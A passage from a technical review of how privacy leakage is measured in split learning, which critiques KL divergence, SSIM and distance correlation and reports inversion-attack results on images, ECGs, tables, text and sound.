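| Defence | MNIST: KL | MNIST: SSIM | MNIST: distance correlation | CIFAR-10: KL | CIFAR-10: SSIM | CIFAR-10: distance correlation |
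|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped activations | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Stepped activation function | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Leak loss on distance correlation | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Leak loss on SSIM | 2.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

On CIFAR-10, training against distance correlation gave the joint lowest distance correlation, 0.6, but it also gave a KL divergence of 0.7, lower than the 0.9 of the network with no defence. Pham and colleagues interpret a lower KL divergence as more leakage, so by that measure the defence increased leakage. The leak loss doesn't prevent this, because distance correlation doesn't depend on which values occur. Training can therefore lower it while the histogram of the activations moves closer to that of the image.

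*Federated Two-stage Learning with Sign-based Voting* (2021) applies the opposite rule to the same kind of defence. It repeats the argument by Vepakomma and colleagues that minimising distance correlation also minimises KL divergence, and concludes that the smashed data become harder to invert. By this rule, the fall from 0.9 to 0.7 would be a success. The argument has the same flaws as the original, but the example shows that two teams could report the same number as evidence for opposite conclusions.

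On MNIST, training to reduce distance correlation gave a score of 0.8, higher than the 0.7 from dropping activations, a method that doesn't target that score. The paper doesn't report the distance correlation for the undefended network, so it's unclear whether this training lowered it.

Training a binarised client layer against SSIM produced another conflict. On MNIST, this lowered SSIM from 0.2 to 0.1 compared with binarising alone, partly because training set some filters to zero, but it also lowered KL divergence from 3.7 to 3.1. On CIFAR-10, it raised KL divergence from 2.4 to 2.9. Most of the smaller differences are 0.2 or less, and the paper doesn't report how much the scores vary between training runs, so some of them may be due to chance.

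Distance correlation on MNIST was 0.5 for this combination, against 0.8 for an ordinary network with the same leak loss. Part of that gap may come from the two-valued activations rather than from lost information. In *Notes on the interpretation of dependence measures*, Böttcher (2020) simulated pairs of variables with the same underlying dependence and changed only their individual distributions, for example from normal to uniform. The distance correlation changed systematically, and Böttcher warns against using it to rank dependencies when those distributions differ. For variables with many dimensions, Böttcher recommends comparing the p-values of independence tests instead, but that doesn't help measure leakage because smashed data are already known to depend on the input.

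### Adding layers to the client

Pham and colleagues then added layers to the client's part of the binarised CIFAR-10 network, either by moving the next convolutional layers over from the server or by repeating the client's first layer and leaving the server's part unchanged.

| Client's layers | Accuracy | KL divergence | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 83.6% | 2.35 | 0.12 |
| Two, one moved from the server | 81.6% | 2.64 | 0.08 |
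| Three, two moved from the server | 81.1% | 2.58 | 0.05 |
| Two, first layer repeated | 84.7% | 2.81 | 0.11 |
| Three, first layer repeated | 86.0% | 2.87 | 0.09 |

They conclude that moving layers reduces leakage more than repeating them. For three layers, SSIM supports this conclusion, since it is 0.05 with moving and 0.09 with repeating, and a lower SSIM indicates less leakage. KL divergence supports the opposite, since it is 2.58 with moving and 2.87 with repeating, and a lower KL divergence indicates more leakage. The two scores also disagree about whether moving a third layer helped, because it lowered both of them.

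Pham and colleagues attribute the advantage of moved layers to the smaller feature maps that later convolutions usually produce. This fits the SSIM results, because a smaller map loses fine detail and the evaluator has to resize it or the image. A histogram of a two-valued channel, however, depends only on the share of activations that are +1, not on the size of the map. If the KL scores do come from histograms, the difference between 2.64 and 2.58 reflects only a small shift in those shares across the channels and has no clear connection to how well the server could rebuild a photograph.

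They recommend two client layers, with the first one repeated, because accuracy goes up and each extra layer adds a lot of computation for the client. The accuracy results support that choice better than either leakage score does.

### Reading a disagreement

When two scores conflict, the evaluator should work out which property of the data each score reflects and whether an attacker could reverse the change to that property.

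If KL divergence rose and the other two scores did not change, the distribution of values changed but their arrangement didn't. The evaluator can look for a function that converts activation values back into brightness values. If the channel is a negative or a dimmed copy of the image, one such function restores the image. No function can restore it from a channel with only two values, because many brightness levels share each value, but other channels may supply the missing information.

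If SSIM fell and distance correlation across the batch stayed high, the likely causes are a change of scale, a reversal of light and dark, or shifted pixels. Stretching or inverting the channel and recomputing SSIM tests for the first two. For small shifts, a score such as LPIPS can help because it depends less on exact pixel alignment, as Cihangiroglu and colleagues point out. If none of these explains the low SSIM, the client's layers may have rearranged the image in a way that a decoder could learn.

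If distance correlation falls while SSIM stays the same, the channels still resemble the images as much as before, but the distances between samples have changed. A few very large activations can cause this by outweighing the rest. Scaling every channel to the same spread and recomputing distance correlation will show whether they are the cause.

Even if all three scores indicate that a code is safe, the evaluator should still consider whether an attacker with matched pairs could invert it, as with the code in the last row of the first table.

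## How many samples do the scores need?

SSIM needs only one pair of images, and KL divergence computed from histograms needs enough pixels to fill the bins. Distance correlation, computed with the original formula, needs far more images than a training batch contains. In a batch of 32 or 64, it can be close to 1 even if the smashed data are independent of the images.

### Why small batches inflate distance correlation

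The distances between random points become more alike, relative to their average, as the number of dimensions grows. If each coordinate is an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1, the distance between two points in one dimension has an average of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.24. In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, the average is 22.6 and the standard deviation is still 0.24.

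Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *The distance correlation t-test of independence in high dimension*, showed that this can inflate the score. If the inputs are all equally far apart, and so are the smashed data, each double-centred table has one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else, always in the same ratio, as with the one-hot codes. Each table is then a multiple of the other, so R is exactly 1 even if the smashed data are pure noise.

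The high score comes entirely from the diagonal, because every sample is at distance 0 from itself in both tables. Cope (2009), in *Discussion of: Brownian distance covariance*, identified the diagonal as a source of bias that grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of samples.

Székely and Rizzo give an example with 30 samples of unrelated data, where the distance correlation score was 0.43 in one dimension, 0.89 in 16 and 0.999 in 2,048. Each value comes from a single random draw, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the values are R or R². They also run slightly high. For 64 dimensions the paper prints 0.97, but its formulas for the expected distance covariances imply an R of about 0.95.

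For unrelated data with d independent coordinates on each side, and d of about 16 or more, those formulas reduce to a simple approximation:

R² ≈ 4d / (4d + n)

The table uses it to show the R that an evaluator would typically get from completely unrelated data.

| Dimensions of the input and of the smashed data | 32 samples | 64 samples | 1,024 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
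| 64 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| 3,072 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.74 |

The bias is less extreme for real images, because neighbouring pixels vary together and so an image behaves like data with far fewer dimensions. But the bias is still large. If overall brightness accounted for half of the variance in both the images and the smashed data, the two would score about 0.4 in a batch of 64 even if they were unrelated.

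The true value of R can also be misleading when one side has many more dimensions than the other. *An Updated Literature Review of Distance Correlation* (2017) reports that for normally distributed data with independent coordinates, the true R goes to 0 as one side gains dimensions and the other stays fixed, however strongly the two depend on each other. The review adds that the true value can be near 0 while the estimate is near 1.

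### The corrected estimate

Székely and Rizzo (2009), in *Rejoinder*, responded to Cope with a first correction and later refined it. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) gives the current version, which changes the centring and leaves out the diagonal. For two different samples k and l,

Ãₖₗ = aₖₗ − (sum of row k)/(n − 2) − (sum of column l)/(n − 2) + (sum of the whole table)/((n − 1)(n − 2))

The table B̃ is computed in the same way from the smashed data. The corrected squared distance covariance is the sum of ÃₖₗB̃ₖₗ over all k ≠ l, divided by n(n − 3), so it needs at least four samples. The corrected score, R*², is this covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two corrected distance variances, as before.

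If all distances are equal, every entry of à is 0, so the part that inflated the ordinary score disappears. In the example with 30 samples, the corrected score stayed between −0.11 and 0.12 for dimensions from 1 to 16,384.

R*² can be negative, although it estimates a square, because the corrected covariance averages 0 for unrelated data and chance moves it in both directions. A small negative value means that the sample shows no dependence. R*² is comparable to R², not R.

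The corrected score still has random error. Székely and Rizzo proved that for unrelated data with many dimensions, the standard deviation of R*² is about 1/√(n(n − 3)/2), which is 0.05 for a batch of 32 and 0.02 for a batch of 64. A corrected score of 0.08 from 32 images is therefore consistent with no dependence.

The corrected score may still be biased when dependence exists, because it is a ratio of estimates. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proves that no unbiased estimator exists for centred kernel alignment (CKA), which normalises HSIC the way distance correlation normalises distance covariance. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) found that a common corrected CKA can be far too low when the evaluator samples only some of the features, even if the two representations match perfectly. An evaluator who scores only a few hundred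 of a client's activations to save time could underestimate leakage for the same reason.

The correction also doesn't make a low score better evidence of privacy. The one-hot code described earlier puts all images equally far apart. If each image appears once, its corrected score is exactly 0, although a lookup table recovers every image.

### What this means for a leak loss

The *NoPeek* code by Vepakomma and colleagues computes the ordinary estimate on each batch, so part of the loss is bias, which training can lower without hiding any information about the images. For example, suppose the images have 3,072 independent coordinates and the smashed data are pure noise that reveals nothing about them. In a batch of 64, R is almost 1 if the noise is spread equally across 4,096 activations, but about 0.47 if one activation is so large that it determines all the distances.

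Low scores are also hard to interpret without the batch size. Vepakomma and colleagues report that their leak loss lowered distance correlation from 0.6 to 0.22. In a batch of 64, the ordinary estimate for two unrelated, normally distributed variables is typically about 0.22, so a score that low from such a batch could come entirely from the estimate's bias. The same score from 10,000 images would reflect real dependence.

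Adding noise, a common defence, can raise the ordinary score. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that adding noise to a representation or shuffling its pairs raised CKA but not the corrected CKA. Noise spreads the data over more dimensions, which increases the bias. Ordinary distance correlation could rise in the same way when a client adds noise to its smashed data.

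A client could train on R*² instead. It would have to skip the square root, which fails for negative values, and set negative scores to zero so that training doesn't fit random error. Whichever loss the client uses, the evaluator should compute the final score on a large set of images that the client did not train on.

### The cost of comparing every pair

For n samples, each table needs n(n − 1)/2 distances. A batch of 64 has 2,016 pairs, but 10,000 images have about 50 million, and a full 10,000 × 10,000 table of 32-bit numbers takes up 400 megabytes.

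Kontemeniotis, Vargiakakis and Tsagris (2025), in *On independence testing using the (partial) distance correlation*, describe a much faster method that works only when both variables are single numbers. Its running time grows as n log n. For larger inputs, Vepakomma and colleagues mention an approximation that projects the data onto random directions. Otherwise the evaluator can process the full table in blocks. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) used blocks to compute a corrected CKA on 25,000 samples. With shuffled pairs the score was at most 0.00054, so the bias had practically vanished.

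### Two histograms from the same distribution

Small samples bias the histogram version of KL divergence in the opposite direction. They raise the score, which researchers interpret as less leakage.

Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, derived how much two histograms differ by chance when both come from the same distribution. With k bins, n values in one histogram and m in the other, the average KL divergence is approximately

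(k − 1)/2 × (1/n + 1/m)

A check of the formula with 10,000 simulations, using 10 bins and 500 values per histogram, gave an average of 0.0091 nats. The formula predicts 0.0090 nats.

A 28 by 28 pixel image has 784 values. If a feature map of the same size had values from the same distribution, the estimated KL divergence between the two would be about 0.04 nats with 32 bins and 0.33 with 256. Switching from 32 bins to 256 would therefore seem to reduce leakage, even though the network had not changed.

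The second figure is only a rough guide, because 784 pixels are too few for 256 bins. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least five expected values in every bin, which limits 784 pixels to about 156 bins. Even if each pixel were equally likely to fall in any of the 256 bins, about 12 bins would be empty on average, which would usually make the KL divergence infinite. By the same rule, an 8 by 8 feature map has enough values for at most 12 bins.

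The formula also assumes that the values are independent, but neighbouring pixels are not, so histograms of real images usually differ by more than the formula predicts.

Ba (2026) criticises fixed thresholds for this reason in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*. Companies often check whether their data have changed by adding the KL divergences in both directions, and treat a sum of 0.25 or more as a significant change. For two 256-bin histograms of 784 values each, the sum would average about 0.65 even if the data had not changed, so the threshold has to depend on the number of bins and the sample sizes.

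When some bins are sparse, Ba recommends the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each histogram with the average of the two and never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nats). Karasan and Hekimoğlu found that the chance level of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is a quarter of KL's. Evaluators can't compare its scores with published KL scores because the scales differ.

### The ln N limit

Mutual information is much harder to measure, and a better estimator cannot fully solve the problem. McAllester and Stratos proved that if a method uses N samples to calculate a lower bound on a KL divergence, and the bound is correct with high confidence for every pair of distributions, then it will almost always be below ln N, however large the true divergence is.

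Suppose P is known exactly and the method has N samples, either from Q or from a mixture that draws from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. The mixture gives every outcome at least 1/N of its probability under P, so the KL divergence of P from the mixture is at most ln N. But there is at least a one in four chance that none of the N samples from the mixture was drawn from P, in which case they look exactly like samples from Q. To avoid overestimating the divergence for the mixture, the method therefore has to keep its estimate at or below ln N for Q as well.

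From N pairs, an evaluator can provably guarantee at most 2 ln N + 5 nats of mutual information. With 10,000 images that is 23 nats, whereas an uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes up about 17,000. Guaranteeing even 100 nats would require about 4 × 10²⁰ pairs. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes more generally that the sample size must grow exponentially with the mutual information.

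Estimators without such a guarantee can return larger values. McAllester and Stratos propose subtracting one estimated entropy from another, but the result can be too high or too low. Estimates of a few nats, such as those for the smart meters, therefore can't show that the activations carry little information.

### SSIM and the size of the window

For SSIM, sample size affects only the precision of the average. If scores vary between images with a standard deviation of 0.15, the average over 100 images will typically be off by about 0.015.

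The evaluator's settings can matter far more, including the value range, as the black and white patch showed, and the window size. For example, two pictures might both have an average brightness of 0.2 in the left half and 0.8 in the right, each with its own random grain with a standard deviation of 0.1. In a small window within one half, only the unrelated grain varies, so the score is about 0.04. A single window covering the whole picture also includes the contrast between the dark and bright halves, which both pictures share, so the score is 0.90.

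Using more images would not bring these two results closer together. Any report of SSIM should therefore include the window size, value range, software and any resizing.

### What an average hides

Sun and colleagues describe the usual practice, which is to score every pair of original and reconstruction and average the results. More images make that average more precise, but it can still hide the people who are most exposed. Suppose a hospital compares two defences on 1,000 patients:

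| SSIM of the reconstructions | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| 990 patients | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| The other 10 patients | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 95th percentile | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Maximum | 0.20 | 0.95 |

Defence B has the better average, but an attacker can rebuild ten patients' scans almost perfectly. The 95th percentile doesn't reflect these cases either, because they are only 1% of the patients. The evaluator should report the maximum, the share of patients above a stated score, and percentiles high enough to include small groups.

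Averaging over channels has the same problem, so the score of the most revealing channel matters more than the average. Abuadbba and colleagues, for example, scored 16 ECG channels separately. Even the highest channel score can understate leakage, as with the image that a client split into 48 thumbnails.

Maxima are also biased, since the highest of many scores tends to be high by chance. If 64 channels had independent, normally distributed scores with an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest would typically be about 0.22. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this inflation grows with the number of comparisons. A maximum should therefore be compared with a baseline that is also a maximum.

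### Shuffled pairs as a baseline

An evaluator can measure the bias directly by mixing up which smashed data belong to which image. Gröger and colleagues turn this into a general procedure:

1. Compute the score s on the real pairs.
2. Shuffle the smashed data among the images and compute the score again. Repeat this many times, for example 200.
3. Find the threshold τ that only about 5% of all these scores exceed.
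4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

When the score is the maximum over channels, each round must apply the same shuffle to every channel and then take the maximum. With distance correlation, the extra rounds take little computation because, as Székely and Rizzo point out, a shuffle only reorders the rows and columns of a table that the evaluator has already computed.

Adjusting for the baseline can reverse which of two networks scores higher. A network with an R of 0.97 and a threshold of 0.96 gets an adjusted score of 0.25. Another network, with an R of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.30, gets 0.43, which is stronger evidence of dependence.

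Gröger and colleagues tested the procedure mainly on CKA and other measures of similarity between networks. On random, unrelated data, the raw scores rose with the number of dimensions, while the adjusted scores stayed at zero. In comparisons of real vision and language models, the adjustment removed much of the apparent similarity between larger models.

If the data contain groups, such as several scans of each patient, the evaluator should keep each group together when shuffling, because the guarantee assumes that every shuffled order would be equally likely if the smashed data were unrelated to the images.

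Shuffling also helps with the other two scores. If an image's histogram is as close to other patients' feature maps as to its own, a low KL divergence shows only that the whole dataset has similar brightness. If an all-black reconstruction of a brain scan has a structural similarity of 0.6 because of the dark background, it will score about 0.6 against other patients' scans too.

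## Do the scores work on signals, tables and text?

Most evidence so far comes from images, but clients in split learning also hold heartbeat recordings, patient records and private messages. An evaluator can calculate distance correlation for all of these, though the result depends on what counts as a sample and how the data are scaled. SSIM is meaningless for tables or text. In 2026 experiments on language models, attackers still recovered almost every word from activations trained to have a low distance correlation with the text.

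### Heartbeats

Abuadbba and colleagues extended these measurements from images to time series in 2020. They used 43 of the 48 half-hour heart recordings in a public database. They cut out single heartbeats, scaled each to run from 0 to 1 and shortened it to 128 values. The final set had 26,490 beats of five types, split evenly between training and testing.

The client ran two or three convolutional layers with 16 filters each, so the server received 16 channels per beat. Each channel's score was its distance correlation with the original beat, averaged over 10,000 beats. The most revealing channel scored 0.89 after two layers and 0.86 after three. With eight layers on the client, the top score was still 0.69.

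They also tried differential privacy, adding random noise to the activations. At ε = 1, their strongest setting, by their measures the noise protected every channel, but classification accuracy fell from 98.9% to about 50%. Always guessing one of the common beat types would give 23%.

They concluded that a server could reconstruct the heartbeats, although they ran no reconstruction attack. The "reconstructed" beats in their plots are channels as they left the client. The plots support the conclusion for channels that visibly trace the heartbeat. For the low-scoring channels, it remains unclear what a decoder trained on all 16 together would recover.

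### Dynamic time warping

Abuadbba and colleagues checked their results with a second measure, dynamic time warping (DTW), which compares sequences that may run at different speeds.

1. Compute the difference between every value in the signal and every value in the channel. This gives a table with one row per signal value and one column per channel value.
2. Find the path through the table, from the first pair of values to the last, with the smallest total difference. Each step moves forward in the signal, the channel or both.
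3. Report that total. Zero means that the two match exactly once some stretches are slowed down or sped up.

The score is described as the length of the path, but even a perfect match needs a path with several steps, so a score of zero only makes sense if the score is the total difference.

Delays lower distance correlation within a signal, but DTW tolerates them. However, DTW is sensitive to scale, which distance correlation ignores. The table compares the four-value signal (0, 0, 1, 0) with five possible channels.

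| Channel | DTW (0 = most similar) | Distance correlation within the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0 | 1 |
| Peak one step earlier: (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.33 |
| Upside down: (0, 0, −1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Ten times larger: (0, 0, 10, 0) | 9 | 1 |
| Blank: (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The blank channel has a smaller DTW distance to the signal than the upside-down and enlarged copies do, although anyone could restore the signal from either copy.

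On the heartbeat data, both DTW and distance correlation suggest that adding layers leaves the most revealing channels exposed. With eight layers, DTW rose 84-fold for the least similar channels but only 5-fold for the most similar ones, and the highest distance correlations fell only slightly.

When noise was added, distance correlation fell by 63% for the most revealing channels and by 23% for the least revealing, which suggests that noise protects the revealing channels best. DTW rose 113-fold for the most similar channels and 158-fold for the least similar, which suggests the opposite. Neither comparison is very informative, because a distance correlation that starts low has little room to fall, while DTW has no upper limit and adds up the noise at every step.

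### Why moments in a signal are not separate samples

Abuadbba and colleagues had to shorten each heartbeat to the length of a channel only because they treated each moment in the beat as a sample. If they had treated each whole heartbeat as a sample, they could have compared all 128 of its values with all 16 channels at once.

Shortening also removes detail that may matter for privacy, because averaging neighbouring values flattens narrow peaks. *REAN* (2026), a method for anonymising ECGs, attributes a patient's identity mostly to the shape of the QRS complex, the sharp spike in each beat. It also reports that an attacker who retrains on the anonymised signals can recover some of that identity, so a waveform that looks different from the original may still identify the patient.

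Treating moments as samples also inflates the score, because neighbouring values in a smooth curve are nearly the same. For 32 independent pairs of unrelated, normally distributed values, the ordinary estimate of R is typically about 0.3. If both curves instead consist of eight flat stretches of four values, the estimate is the same as for eight samples, typically about 0.5. A signal that rises at a constant rate has an R of 1 with any channel that also rises at a constant rate, even if that channel does not depend on its input.

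Averaging over 10,000 beats does not remove this bias, because every beat's score contains it. Comparing each channel with beats from other patients would show how much of the 0.89 comes from the shape that all heartbeats share.

### Tables

A row in a patient table might contain age in years, income in dollars and a diagnosis coded as 0 or 1. If two patients differ by 30 years and $10,000, the distance between them is about 10,000, almost all of it from income. With income in thousands of dollars, the distance is 31.6, mostly from age. Changing the units would therefore change the distance correlation for the same smashed data. With income in dollars, a client that sent only the diagnosis would probably score close to zero on a large sample.

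The usual remedy is to divide each column by its standard deviation, but this can give rare categories a large influence on the score. If each disease has its own yes-or-no column, a disease that affects 1% of patients has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so after scaling, a patient who has it is about 10 units away in that column from every patient who doesn't. Numbering the diseases from 1 to 100 instead would make disease 1 look similar to disease 2 and very different from disease 100, for no medical reason.

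An average error over all columns can also hide a serious leak. Take a table with 20 columns, all scaled from 0 to 1, and two attacks:

| | Error in 19 ordinary columns | Diagnosis column | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.1 | Always guesses 0.5 | 0.022 |
| Attack B | 0.3 | Exactly right | 0.086 |

Attack A looks almost four times as accurate, but only attack B reveals who is ill.

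*UIFV* (2024), which presents a reconstruction attack on models whose input columns are divided among several organisations, used a different measure for this reason. It counts a category as recovered only if it is exactly right, and a number if it is within a set tolerance. Evaluators should still report sensitive columns separately, because one column out of 20 changes the overall share of recovered values by only 5 percentage points.

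Histogram KL divergence works for comparing a single column of real values with an attacker's reconstruction, but it ignores which patient each value belongs to.

*UIFV* used SSIM only for images. SSIM compares neighbouring values, but the order of columns in a table is arbitrary, so moving the age column next to the diagnosis column would change the score without changing the information.

### Text and language models

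A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one an ID number. The IDs are only labels, so token 500 is no more similar to token 501 than to token 9,000. The model's first layer replaces each ID with a list of numbers called an embedding. Later layers turn the embeddings into hidden states, one for each token, and the client sends those.

This helps the attacker, who only needs an estimate close enough to pick the right token. Suppose the embedding of "yes" is (1, 0) and that of "no" is (0, 1). If the word is "yes", an estimate of (0.7, 0.4) is off by 0.5, but its nearest token is still "yes", so the attacker recovers the word exactly.

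An attack can also score high on similarity while recovering almost none of the text. *Model Inversion in Split Learning for Personalized LLMs* (2025) compared four attacks on one model. Cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, was 0.83 for the weakest attack and 0.87 for the best. ROUGE, which measures how much of the wording matches, was 0.005 for the weakest and 0.154 for the best.

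For text, researchers usually count the words or tokens that an attacker recovers. The token recovery rate is the share of tokens that the attacker gets right. ROUGE-1 measures how much the recovered text overlaps with the original in single words, regardless of order, and BLEU does the same for short sequences of words.

**Distance correlation.** Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested the *NoPeek* penalty on four language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The client kept the first five layers and the last one, and its training loss included the distance correlation between the input embeddings and the smashed data. The server had a copy of the whole model and ran four attacks. The table shows the results for BiSR, an attack that uses both activations and gradients. Each cell gives the result without a defence,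 then with the penalty.

| Model | CLINC150 (customer requests): recovered text | CLINC150: task accuracy | MentalChat16K (counselling): recovered text | MentalChat16K: answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.75 → 0.68 | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.39 → 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 → 0.79 | 0.84 → 0.00 | 0.99 → 0.62 | 0.39 → 0.03 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.89 → 0.85 | 0.95 → 0.14 | 0.40 → 0.00 |
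| Ministral-3-14B | 1.00 → 0.98 | 0.87 → 0.83 | 1.00 → 0.99 | 0.40 → 0.12 |

ROUGE-1 measures both text recovery and answer quality. The results also cover a third dataset, of banking requests. The attack still scored 0.89 or more in nine of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, and in the other three the model had stopped working. On the banking requests, Llama-3.1-8B ended up with an accuracy of zero and a recovery score of 0.97, so the penalty made the model useless without protecting the text.

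Jin and colleagues don't report the distance correlations that training reached, so their results can't show how closely the score tracks recovery. They also don't specify what counted as a sample. If each text was a sample, a batch had only eight, and the ordinary estimate would be close to 1 whatever the client sent. If each position was a sample, there would be many more, but the samples wouldn't be independent because each hidden state also depends on earlier words. *NoPeek* was also a rival to their own method, though they did try several penalty strengths.

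Distance correlation has also been used to argue that shuffling a model's hidden states hides the text. *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025) describes an attack that recovered prompts almost perfectly from three kinds of shuffled hidden states in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The paper also criticises the distance correlation theory behind two such schemes.

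**KL divergence.** Token IDs and activations have no common scale, so a histogram comparison between them is undefined. Gu, Ye and Liu (2026), in *From Prompts to Responses*, instead used KL divergence to limit mutual information. Their client turns each hidden state into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every dimension, then draws a random value from that bell curve. The penalty for each dimension is its KL divergence from a standard bell curve:

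½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the value is pure noise and the penalty is 0. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, the value carries more information about the text and the penalty is 2.3 nats. The total is an upper limit on the mutual information between the embeddings and what the server receives, so here a low KL divergence means less leakage.

They compared their defence with an earlier one, MID, which also penalises mutual information. Across three models and three datasets, MID lowered the average BLEU score of recovered prompts and responses from 0.80–0.99 to 0.01–0.29, though the models' answers usually got slightly worse. This is a much better result than Jin and colleagues got with distance correlation, but the attacks differed, and these attackers saw no gradients. The random noise probably helped, because it limits what any decoder can recover.

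If a defence adds no noise, a lower leakage estimate may only mean that the defence works against one attacker. Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Schatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, trained a defence that added a small, fixed correction to each hidden state. The share of tokens recovered by the attacker used in training fell to about 50%, but a new attacker trained on the protected states recovered over 85%. They prove that mutual information does not change if the correction can be undone.

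They also prove a limit on the chance of recovering a whole prompt. For a 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 32,000, that chance is at most 10% if the activations carry no more than 29 bits about the prompt. This limit requires all prompts to be equally likely. If a client always sent the same prompt, the mutual information would be zero, but the attacker could guess the prompt every time.

Mutual information can't be used to choose the safest layer at which to split a model. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) cites a proof that different texts almost always produce different hidden states, so the mutual information is at its maximum at every depth. Recovering the text may still get harder with depth. In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026), a simple decoder recovered about 44% of tokens after three layers and 35% after eight. That difference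 may be chance, because results varied by 10 points between runs. The decoder also ignored neighbouring words, so a stronger one could recover more.

An evaluator must also compare each hidden state with the right tokens. A language model learns to predict the next token, so the hidden state at position 5 may reveal token 5, token 6 or both. Scoring it against only one of them could miss the leak.

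An average over tokens can hide how often an attack recovers complete texts. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *LLM-Attack Suite*, attacked 32-token passages from a split GPT-2, an older language model. Giving the attacker the gradients raised token recovery from 94.2% to 97.4%, but raised the share of passages recovered without a mistake from 13.7% to 37.8%. If errors were independent, those token rates, compounded over 32 tokens, would give 15% and 43%.

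Against a defence that blended each activation with a decoy, the attacker recovered at most 1.5% of passages perfectly but still recovered 48% to 66% of the names. A simpler attack recovered every token of template-based synthetic clinical notes, but only 63% of tokens from Wikipedia articles. In separate tests with deliberately planted leaks, Politis and Pappas (2026) found that token accuracy and other privacy scores gave conflicting results for the same leak (*Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys*).

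### Sound

A spectrogram is a grid showing how loud each pitch is at each moment, so an evaluator could apply SSIM to it. Two studies of speech leakage used measures closer to what a listener would notice. *Speech Privacy Leakage from Shared Gradients in Distributed Learning* (2023) used PESQ, a speech-quality measure developed for telephone networks, and errors in the sound features. In *From Sound to Occupancy* (2026), the attacker rebuilt a spectrogram, converted it to sound and ran speech recognition on it. The evaluation then measured intelligibility and the share of words recovered in order. Separate attackers tried to identify the speaker and the speaker's sex.

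SSIM would have the same weaknesses on spectrograms as on photographs. Silent stretches would match perfectly and raise the score, as black backgrounds do, and a small delay or change in pitch would lower it even if every word were still clear.

### Which score suits which data

In this table, distance correlation treats whole images, recordings, rows or texts as samples, and KL divergence compares histograms unless the table says otherwise.

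| Data type | KL divergence | Distance correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Usable with care: ignores where values are | Usable with many images | Usable after an attack |
| Heartbeats and other signals | Usable with care: signal and channel need one scale | Usable with many recordings | Undefined in its standard two-dimensional form |
| Tables | Usable with care: one column at a time, after an attack | Usable with care: depends on units and coding | Undefined: column order is arbitrary |
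| Text | Undefined for histograms; usable with care as a limit on mutual information | Usable with care: on embeddings, not token IDs | Undefined |
| Sound | Usable with care: ignores the order of sounds | Usable with many recordings | Usable with care: on spectrograms, after an attack |

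## Does a better score mean that a defence works?

A better score shows that training changed the property the score measures, but an attacker may still recover the input through some other property. When a client trains its layers to have a low distance correlation with the raw data, its images become harder to rebuild, as long as the server follows the protocol. But a 2024 attack still recovered much of their structure, and a server that controls the training can cancel the defence.

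A defence can also improve privacy without getting a better score. For example, binarised split learning did not increase pixel error under the hijacking attack, although far fewer of the reconstructions were readable.

### Distance correlation as a training target

Vepakomma and colleagues turned distance correlation into a leak loss in 2019 and named the defence NoPeek. The client and the server train the network to minimise

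α₁ · DCOR(X, Z) + α₂ · CCE(Y_true, Y)

DCOR(X, Z) is the distance correlation between a batch of raw inputs and their smashed data. CCE is the categorical cross-entropy, a classification loss that grows as the predictions Y move away from the correct labels. The weights α₁ and α₂ set how much accuracy the client will give up for a lower distance correlation.

The client can compute the DCOR term without the server, because it has both X and Z. When the server returns the gradient of the classification loss, the client adds the gradient of the DCOR term and updates its layers with the sum. The server updates its own layers using only the classification loss.

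The 2019 version uses the logarithm of the distance correlation, so the pressure to reduce the score grows as the score falls. Lowering the score by 0.01 reduces the logarithm by about 0.01 when the score is 0.9, and by about 0.05 when it is 0.2.

On MNIST, the leak loss lowered distance correlation from 0.95 to 0.19. On microscope images of colorectal tissue, it lowered distance correlation from 0.92 to 0.33 while accuracy stayed at about 0.69, though training took more epochs. Distance correlation was already below 0.34 on MNIST and 0.46 on the tissue images in the first few epochs, which matters because the server receives smashed data from the start.

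The paper's abstract gives KL divergence as its measure of leakage, but the experiments report only distance correlation. The derivation connecting the two fails, so these results show only that training lowered distance correlation, which was part of the training loss.

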